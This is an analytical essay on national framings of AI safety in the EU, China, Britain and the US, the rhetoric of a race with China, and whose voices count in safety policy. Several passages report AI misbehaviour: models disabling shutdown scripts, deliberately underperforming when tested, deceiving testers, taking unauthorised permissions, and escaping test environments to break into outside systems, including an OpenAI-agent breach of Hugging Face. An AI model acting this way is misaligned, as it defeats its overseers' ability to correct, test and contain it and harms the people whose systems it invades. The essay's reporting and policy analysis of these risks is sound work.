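Guo and Zhang do not list their documents, but working backwards from their scores and counts gives about 7,450 windows of text for the EU, 6,200 for China and only 2,010 for the United States.

The claim that American policy treats safety as an engineering property is very fragile because it depends on two words that officials apparently used once each. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 American windows, the number that a single occurrence would produce. The EU texts contain "robustness" 31 times.

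The European result is more reliable, since "safety" and "health" share 715 windows. The Chinese result falls in between. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, the equivalent of about nine separate occurrences, and *anquan* is in 128 of them. But *anquan* is in 37 percent of all the Chinese windows, so many words usually appear near it. "Rights and interests" always shares a window with *anquan*, and scores slightly lower than "stability" only because it is less common.

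The dictionary is a more serious problem. The 49 American terms in the study's appendix occur 1,934 times in a text of about 2,010 tokens, which is far too often for ordinary government writing. Apparently the program deleted every English word outside the dictionary before it looked for pairs. If so, a window meant to cover one complicated clause could stretch over several paragraphs. Any word the researchers left out of the dictionary also could not appear in the results. Some of the terms they included, such as "notified body", the EU's term for an approved certifier, could hardly appear in more than one jurisdiction's documents. The finding that EU documents use EU legal terms is therefore true but close to automatic.

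The program also seems to have stored variants of a phrase as separate words. In the list of words near "safety", "high risk" appears on two lines for the EU, with 15 windows each, although the appendix lists 440 occurrences. Guo and Zhang draw a conclusion from the absence of "conformity assessment" from that list, but the phrase may be missing for a similar reason.

The only American text the study names is Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The most frequent term in the American documents is "automated system" (209 occurrences), ahead of "AI" (151). "Privacy", "discrimination" and "surveillance" are also common. This is the vocabulary of the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which came out in October 2022, before the period the study covers. The study doesn't list its documents, so readers can't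 confirm that the Blueprint is among them. There is little trace of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but the study's dictionary lacks words like "dominance" and "adversary", so it would have missed the plan's language even if the plan were included.

Such a corpus would explain why "right" has links to 18 of the 49 other terms in the American network but only 15 in the European one, which does not fit an account in which Europeans protect rights and Americans optimise systems. "Risk" is the most linked term in the American network, with 19 links, one more than "right". "Safety" has 14 links in all three networks.

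Genre could explain much of the remaining difference. The EU's main text is a law about putting products on a market. The Chinese words with the highest eigenvector centrality, including "generated content", "label" and "add", read like China's 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated material. Guo and Zhang needed a baseline, such as the same comparison between two American administrations or between an EU law and an EU strategy paper. If the networks differed as much within one government as between governments, the differences would be little evidence of distinct national ways of governing.

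### Do the three govern different objects?

Guo and Zhang go much further than word counts, arguing that the three governments regulate "ontologically distinct objects" and that this makes coordination "operationally impossible to align through mere technical adjustment". They allow that policymakers can understand each other's texts, and that practice may differ from what the texts prescribe.

Governments require different procedures in the name of safety, such as a conformity assessment in Brussels and a filing with the regulator in Beijing, and completing one does not complete the other. But both procedures can apply to the same model. Governments with quite different laws have long recognised each other's inspections of machinery and medical products, so different procedures don't make agreement impossible.

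Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance research group based in Beijing and Singapore, disagrees with the stronger claim. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, he said that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" and that the difference lies in "how risks are framed and prioritised". His organisation has an interest in finding common ground, but readers can check his view against what Chinese officials have published.

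### Loss of control in China's framework

TC260 issued the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has revised it every September since. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guides the work, and research institutes and companies take part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is not law. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without rushing into new binding rules.

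The second edition of TC260's framework came out on 15 September 2025, with finer risk categories and a scheme for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also added a principle that paired trustworthy use with preventing loss of control. TC260 raised the possibility of sudden "leaps" in AI's intelligence, in China Daily's English rendering. Also in China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They took the document as a guide to the thinking of China's technical experts and policy advisers,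 a more modest claim than saying it shows what the leadership intends.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats the danger as less hypothetical. Its preface says AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through models that learn and improve recursively, and calls for vigilance about whether AI's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. The framework still lists escape from human control among AI's wider effects on society, but it also lists misbehaviour among flaws in the models themselves. According to that entry, to finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions.

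A box beside this entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after users told them to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. In the last example, models trying to raise their test scores used flaws in the test environment to escape and break into real outside systems. TC260 names no company, but this example closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face that summer.

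American developers test for these problems and describe them in nearly the same terms. The problems are hard to reconcile with Guo and Zhang's picture of a Chinese state that understands AI safety as social stability. The texts they studied end in 2025, so China may have changed since, but the principle about loss of control dates from September of that year.

TC260's framework counts output that breaks Chinese law as a safety risk. In the entry on supply chains, TC260 accuses "certain countries" of using export controls to cut off chips and software, which puts American trade policy on the same list as hallucinations and poisoned data. The framework also calls promoting innovation the first priority. The American and Chinese lists overlap heavily on how models behave, but much less on what models may say and who may buy the chips.

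The language on loss of control also has political backing. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the non-profit MIRI, quotes a 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". TC260's fifth principle contains the same list in the same order. MIRI collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection leans that way. The day after the new edition appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it while calling for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). A document that diplomats quote abroad is partly a message to foreigners, so it may not be a plain record of priorities at home.

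### From "safety" to "security" in Britain and America

The two English-speaking governments moved in the other direction. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit so that advances in AI would not surprise the country or the world. The institute's early remit included loss of control and effects on society. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

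The government said the new name better described the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with that exclusion unless bias had never been much of its work. The announcement's title, "Tackling AI Security Risks to Unleash Growth and Deliver Plan for Change", presents security as a condition for economic growth, and therefore as something a business-minded government can support.

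Critics suspected another motive, which was to please the American government. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Politico headlined its report "Britain dances to JD Vance's tune as it renames AI institute". The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, though a government that wanted to keep American cooperation on testing would have had a practical reason to choose a word that American officials liked.

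The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". Under Biden, its concerns had included public safety and individual rights as well as national security. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the new center to work with industry on voluntary standards, test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and examine the AI systems of foreign adversaries. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but in the same statement he promised that American systems would meet national security standards.

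In Entman's terms, the new wording mainly changes what is named as the cause. The Bletchley signatories had included both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. A security problem usually involves an enemy, such as a terrorist, a hacker or a hostile state, and the natural remedy is to stop that enemy, whereas a safety problem can arise even when everyone means well. An institute's name doesn't determine what its staff test, since a team studying cyberattacks can easily find a model that attacks without being asked to. The Hugging Face breach was an accident at OpenAI and a security failure at Hugging Face, so neither "safety" nor "security" alone fully describes it.

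The new names make some harms harder to raise. For example, if an automated system unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant's complaint fits loosely under "safety" but hardly at all under "security".

### Has the new vocabulary lowered the bar?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) are harsher, and they criticise the AI safety movement as well as the governments now dropping its language. They work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry's power. They argue that AI developers and safety organisations took over the terms of safety engineering, discarded the requirements attached to them, and used fear of China to justify the military use of unproven systems.

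Their standard comes from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, separated measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. He thought experts could measure the risk, but in a democracy the decision belonged to institutions that took public attitudes into account. He regarded experts making that decision themselves as a mark of autocracy. For nuclear plants he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life, which gave engineers a number to design for. Engineers still grade safety systems numerically. At the lowest of four levels, a system may fail in 1 to 10 percent of the cases where someone needs it, and at the highest, in no more than 0.01 percent.

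Khlaaf and Myers West show how AI developers changed the meaning of established safety terms. A safety case used to be a structured argument, with evidence, that a system was acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers use one to show that a system meets an existing target, whereas Google DeepMind's framework uses one to set the target. Red-teaming meant staging an attack on an organisation's defences, but AI companies use the word for probing a model for harmful answers. "Safety" itself came to mean that a model follows human intentions or lacks dangerous capabilities. A military official who reads these terms may assume that they still imply the established standards.

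The rest of their argument is about the race with China. If falling behind is the greatest danger, slow testing becomes a danger too. They quote Vance's remark about hand-wringing and point out that the "reliable power plants" he went on to call for are reliable because safety engineers worried about them. The US Defense Department's Task Force Lima, whose job was to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence, relied on general capability tests. Its successor is a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Commercial models also give an enemy new ways to attack, for example by tampering with training data. A country that lowers its standards to stay ahead could therefore end up weaker, which is the self-fulfilling prophecy of their subtitle. They don't think a turn to "security" solves this, because safety failures and security failures cause each other.

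They show convincingly that the words have changed and that nobody has agreed on a number for AI. But they give no example of an authority approving a system under the new vocabulary that it would have rejected under the old one. Their most disturbing example is the Israeli military's use of AI to recommend targets in Gaza despite known errors. It is evidence that an army fielded poorly tested systems, but they don't trace that decision to how AI companies define safety.

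The best reply is that the older methods require knowing what a system is for. Khlaaf and Myers West insist on this themselves, noting that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. But a company that has just trained a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it, or even keep running it, before the model has a single defined use. Harm may come from a stranger using the model for their own purposes, or from the model doing something nobody requested. Capability tests are a crude way to inform that decision, but nobody could write a traditional safety case for it. Khlaaf and Myers West called concerns about models acting on their own speculative. That view was easier to defend in April 2025 than after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company. TC260, which has no stake in the American industry's vocabulary,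 now lists the same behaviour.

This reply doesn't justify using a general capability score as grounds for letting a model pick targets, because that use is specific, the people at risk are identifiable, and the old standards apply in full. It also doesn't supply the number an engineer would need to grade the whole system, which is how often all the safeguards fail together. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5 percent failure rate in the jailbreak tests would be within the lowest engineering level if it were a failure rate in real use, but testers chose the requests.

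## How did safety become part of a race with China?

American executives and officials were describing AI as a race with China years before ChatGPT. At first the race had little to do with safety. Technology companies brought it up when Congress threatened to regulate them, and military contractors did so when they wanted the Pentagon to spend more. Safety entered the argument later. Some people now treat safety rules as a handicap that would let China win. Others want the United States to stay ahead because a country with a lead can slow down and check its work without falling behind.

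### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing a race began that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by a journalist who thinks the race story has done harm. The article draws on a paper that the journalist was writing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and two others. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave had warned that talk of a race could help to start one, and could do damage even if nobody was racing, because people who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety.

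Mark Zuckerberg used the argument in the Senate that year, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Contractors made a similar case for military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. His company received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

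In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reported that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended more research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In January 2025 it extended the controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in the "Diffusion Rule". Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) supports the rule in principle and proposes strengthening it.

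Worries about catastrophe and worries about China began to merge with the chip controls. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the controls to a few officials and advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT's release, some members of the administration came to think that AI able to do most human work might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate the rest. If they were right, the most dangerous technology would also be the most valuable to build first. Matheny's background shows that someone with safety concerns was involved, but not that those concerns decided the policy.

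Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two of the think tanks that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's policy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

### How often did the press describe a race?

CSET had tried to measure how far the idea had spread. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million American news items from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. To detect four frames, they searched for set phrases, such as "arms race" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

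| Frame | What it predicts or describes | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between governments or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | Machines replace human labour | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI brings enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons choose their own targets | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

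Competition was the most common of the four, but more than 95 percent of the articles used none of them. A lot of the coverage was plain financial news.

Imbrie and colleagues report that the competition frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015 but rose over the period as a whole. Both can be true if the share jumped, fell back and then levelled off above where it began. The early peak makes the study harder to use as a history of the race with China, because it came two years before the Chinese plan.

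The study's definition of competition probably explains this, because it included contests between two companies. Google was the organisation that appeared most often in those articles. About three in ten uses came from press-release services such as PR Newswire, where a firm announcing its "competitive" AI product could easily match the search. The study also has no category for safety. It counted the phrase "existential risk" towards Killer Robots, so an article about losing control of AI would have been grouped with articles about weapons. The study is good evidence that most reporters before 2021 wrote about AI without an overarching narrative, but weak evidence of how many believed in a race with China.

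### One frame, opposite policies

By the time Joe Biden left office, both parties officially saw AI as a race with China. In his farewell address he said that America, not China, must lead the development of AI, and warned that without safeguards AI "could spawn new threats". His administration had acted on both concerns. It restricted chip exports to China and, through Executive Order 14110, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

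Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Trump ordered a new plan, *Winning the Race*, which came out that July. Before it came out, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the ban did not become law. Its supporters had warned that America would otherwise lose to China.

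Both presidents can use the race frame because it doesn't specify a remedy. The frame is that China may get ahead and that this would be terrible. A government can respond by holding China back or by speeding up its own companies. Whether officials see safety rules as helpful depends on another belief. An official who thinks a badly tested model is itself a threat to the country will want tests as well as a lead, while one who mainly fears delay will want fewer rules.

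The two administrations also differed less than their rhetoric suggested. Anthropic welcomed the 2025 plan's emphasis on safety testing and security coordination, and said that many of its recommendations matched what the company had asked for. It still wanted strict export controls and rules making AI companies disclose more, and presented both as "crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership".

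China's leaders also treat AI as a competition. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that in July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, although they kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content rules. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at a Peking University school, thinks they too were trading oversight for speed. He admits that the evidence is circumstantial, since outsiders can't observe how Beijing makes such decisions.

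### What three companies told the White House

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what the Action Plan should contain. The request itself framed the plan as a way to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the federal page that collects the answers. Just Security lists news publishers and civil-liberties groups among the respondents, along with the companies.

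OpenAI (2025) opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's order about "global dominance". Anthropic (2025) began by strongly supporting the effort to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership". Google also welcomed the goal, according to Abiri, who quotes all three. The companies' talk of dominance proves little, because they were repeating the wording of the question they were answering. The policies they asked for are more informative.

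| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | China wants to overtake the United States by 2030, while conflicting state laws slow American companies | Extremely capable AI may arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, and the country has to prepare | A "global AI competition" whose outcome depends on policy |
| Threat | The Chinese Communist Party abroad, "layers of laws and bureaucracy" at home | China's progress on AI with military uses, and an energy shortage that drives developers overseas | Separate state laws on frontier models |
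| Remedy | Federal rules that override state ones, voluntary partnership with government, copyright reform, infrastructure, export controls | Government testing of models, tighter chip controls, security standards for AI labs, more electricity, faster federal adoption | Federal rules that override state laws on frontier models |

In its public summary, OpenAI wrote that people's freedom to use AI needed protection from "autocratic powers" and from the laws and bureaucracy that might get in the way. This presents foreign dictatorships and American state legislatures as threats to the same freedom. McKay reported in *OpenAI Pushes for ‘Freedom to Innovate’ in U.S. AI Action Plan* that the company directly linked excessive state regulation to the loss of American competitiveness.

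Anthropic used the race to ask for more government involvement. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, identified tighter chip controls and government-run security testing as leading requests. Anthropic described the problem as a machine that would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields within two years. That is close to a safety argument, and it would support testing even without competition from China. The company put it in a document about American dominance, presumably because the reader had asked for one.

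Abiri treats all three submissions as pleas for "regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation". This describes OpenAI's and Google's submissions well but Anthropic's rather badly. His reading of Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress has a similar problem. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a pause would hand power to adversaries, and Abiri reads this as encouraging acceleration "rather than regulation". But the hearing was about how to regulate AI, and Amodei still cites his testimony as a case for regulation.

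The policies each company proposed would also have helped that company. A single federal standard is cheaper to follow than fifty state standards. Export controls on chips hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic, unlike Nvidia, loses no chip sales from them. Anthropic also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry, about 4 percent of American grid capacity.

### Is the race a fiction?

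*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors, claims that the story of a race with China misrepresents China's aims, and that American companies have used it to get contracts, chip controls and lighter rules. There is plenty of evidence for the second claim. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full page in the Washington Post to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion.

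But a warning can be true even if people profit from it. The story's usefulness to Wang or Aschenbrenner is a reason to check it, but doesn't show whether it is true.

Abiri accepts that AI matters for national security and asks whether dropping safety rules would help. He calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects all three claims it depends on: that speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that the speed gained is worth more to security than the oversight lost.

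Abiri says that any particular American advantage expires within months, and he cites figures showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published later by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, almost two years after the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have caught up. Abiri is right that each advantage is short-lived, but by the time one expires there is usually a newer American model with another, so the overall lead has lasted.

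His claim about regulation is the weakest. He writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", and acknowledges in a footnote that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. The comparison may not apply to AI, because car makers knew what they had to reduce and could measure it at the exhaust pipe, while AI developers often can't measure the danger.

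His third objection is the strongest because it holds even if China is racing as hard as it can. Dangerous capabilities spread, and a model that helps someone design a pathogen threatens Americans whichever country trained it. Dropping safety tests can therefore weaken the United States. Khlaaf and Myers West made a similar argument about military systems.

### Why a lead might matter

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) draws on the writings of those who take the race most seriously to describe their position, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". They expect AI systems to eventually become good enough to do AI research. From then on, the country with the better systems would also improve them faster, and a small lead would grow until no other country could catch up. The leader would use these systems to develop weapons and cyberattacks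 against which its rivals had no defence, perhaps even ones that could disable their nuclear forces.

If this is right, Abiri's figures about how quickly rivals catch up are no longer reassuring, because they describe the period before the gap starts to grow. Aschenbrenner thought that once the gap is growing, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Amodei wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead might become a durable one. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, as Amadori and colleagues quote him, finds it plausible that AI could reach such a point, though he stresses how many assumptions have to hold first.

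A more ordinary argument for leading in AI doesn't depend on believing in sudden dominance. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that democracies should lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern these systems, and that democracies already have a large advantage in computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, which supports the claim of a large advantage, though it is unclear how much that advantage will matter.

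As Amadori and colleagues observe, the dominance doctrine assumes that the winner can control what it has built. This is a serious weakness, because if nobody can control superintelligence, the first country to build it will be the first to face the catastrophe. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI might escape human control when he writes about safety, but assuming that it would obey the Chinese government when he writes about China. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the country would be leading in, by how much and for how long, since drones need factories, minerals and trained crews as well as AI. He adds that an overwhelming American lead might tempt China to attack before that lead became permanent.

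Amodei partly answers the charge of inconsistency in a passage that Bauschard himself quotes. He writes that Chinese projects would run the risk of losing control, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could use AI to dominate democracies by force, so he can consistently worry about both outcomes. His description of the risks as ones "that US companies are carefully preventing" is harder to defend, because he wrote it two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

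### A slowdown that keeps the lead

That passage comes from an essay published on 12 September 2026, in which Amodei tried to join the two ideas. Until then he had mostly argued against slowing down. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. (AI company employees published a separate letter under the similar title "Pacing the Frontier".)

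He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents in the Hugging Face breach had acted as what he called a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three parts. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from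 China, and to stop smuggling and the use of foreign data centres to evade the controls.

By Bauschard's account, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Yet he hopes that slowing down might give safety research "even an extra year or two". If Chinese models are about half a year behind, the American lead is too short for that, so either the lead has to grow or China has to agree to slow down too. This is probably why an essay about restraint says so much about chips. In the plan, export controls extend the lead, which makes time for the safety work.

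ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and read what American researchers publish. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies so closely. On this view, the United States could limit its companies' computing power and lose only part of its lead. If companies instead held finished models back for longer tests, the gap might not shrink at all. These estimates are rough, and they depend on how much Chinese companies rely on American ones, which nobody outside those companies can measure well. If they are even half right, they greatly weaken the usual objection to the United States acting alone.

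Trump did not want to slow down. The next day he complained of "very negative forces" exaggerating the danger. *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* (Chen) quotes him as wanting to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks had already put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, presents Trump's and Amodei's positions as two answers to how much safety should come before speed. Both assume that the US has a lead, but Amodei would give up some of it for safety, while Trump wants to keep all of it.

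### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials and newspapers paid more attention to what the essay said about chips than to the slowdown it proposed. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. The ministry was treating a chief executive's personal essay as American policy, although the American president had rejected its main proposal a day earlier. The ministry's charge was more reasonable on chips, since Amodei was asking Washington to tighten controls it had introduced four years earlier.

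In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and building "exclusive small clubs". The state newspaper China Daily used the same image in 2026, when it likened Amodei's plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The comparison is fairly accurate about the order of his steps, because democratic companies would settle the standards before anyone approached Beijing. But China Daily went too far in suggesting that he would leave China out altogether, since his plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments.

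The Chinese replies also included a safety argument. An editorial in the Global Times, another state-backed paper, said that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily wanted the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone, and said that treating AI as a zero-sum race made this harder. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had said much the same in 2018, though the argument also suits China's interests as the country under export controls.

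Some Chinese developers feel the pressure of a race but don't think of it as a national one. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that AI would soon match him at the work he had spent years mastering. He reasoned that other companies would build it anyway if he stopped, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He distrusted OpenAI and especially Anthropic, and wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap. He is one engineer, but American executives give nearly the same reason for continuing.

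Less than two weeks after the exchange over Amodei's essay, Trump and Xi met, and their governments agreed to hold talks on AI. On 25 September the Americans announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The Americans said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. "Super intelligence" suggests a focus on future systems that people might fail to control, while "AI" is broad enough to include chips.

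## Who is treated as entitled to speak about safety?

Within one week in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI, and six technology executives signed a safety accord with Donald Trump. The organisers of both events gave these people standing, meaning they treated them as people whose views on the matter count. Standing affects which frames people hear. In Entman's example of the Gulf War, few Americans heard the case for negotiation because nobody with standing in Washington was making it.

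### Expertise, access and privilege

People use the elite frame for two opposite purposes. Some use it to argue that only a small group can speak about safety, because safety work takes rare expertise or access to models that few outsiders see. Others use it to accuse a privileged group of using talk about safety to gain attention, money or freedom from rules. In Entman's terms, people making the first argument see a dangerous technology as the problem and qualified people as the remedy, while those making the second see the small group itself as the problem.

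Expertise and access are separate reasons to give people standing, since a professor may understand language models better than most company staff but have no way to examine an unreleased one. A third reason is that the decision will affect them. In the Noema magazine essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that citizens can decide whether the police should use software to predict crime without knowing how engineers train it, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

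He is right about that kind of question, but a citizens' assembly could not have determined whether GPT-6 Astra could break out of a browser. Chauncey Starr's division of labour for nuclear power covers both kinds of question, with experts measuring a risk and democratic institutions deciding whether to accept it.

### Who testified in the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave 15 hours of recorded testimony on topics ranging from general principles of regulation to journalism and election deepfakes. The paper's appendix gives each witness's background.

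| Background | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| Industry combined with academia or research, or formerly in industry | 5 |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point counts ten of sixteen, although the appendix names 21. The appendix's labels put the industry's share between 38 and 62 percent, depending on how one counts people like Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach places in both academia and industry. Five of the eight industry witnesses came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM, and the other three ran smaller companies and testified about deepfakes.

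The senators heard from people whom AI affects, but mostly from organised businesses. Three witnesses spoke for news publishers, broadcasters and magazines. Nobody on the list represented a trade union, or the older people and Black communities who Leach says bear more than their share of AI's present harms.

### Three accounts of AI, and the rules they discouraged

Leach found three accounts of AI that industry witnesses often gave and senators repeated. In the first, AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman told the senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated the cash value of artificial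 general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the American stock market. Benefits that large would make almost any rule that delays them look unjustified.

The second account is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. This account made a pause look futile. Some experts wanted one, but Blumenthal said, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Leach takes this as giving up on laws that would slow AI down. But Blumenthal was only predicting that a pause would not happen, and his complaint about the lack of law enforcers may well mean that he wants more of them.

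Leach calls the third account AI nationalism. In this account, American companies build technology that carries American values, so regulation should be American too, and limits on what companies may build look foreign as well as costly. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, contrasted China's state-driven approach with Europe's rights-driven one and America's market-driven one, and warned against copying China. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself.

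Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's claims that nobody can stop AI and that strict rules would stall it. A company could consistently believe both if it thinks that somebody will build AI whatever Congress does and that American rules affect only who builds it first. This is the race argument again, and it needs its own evidence.

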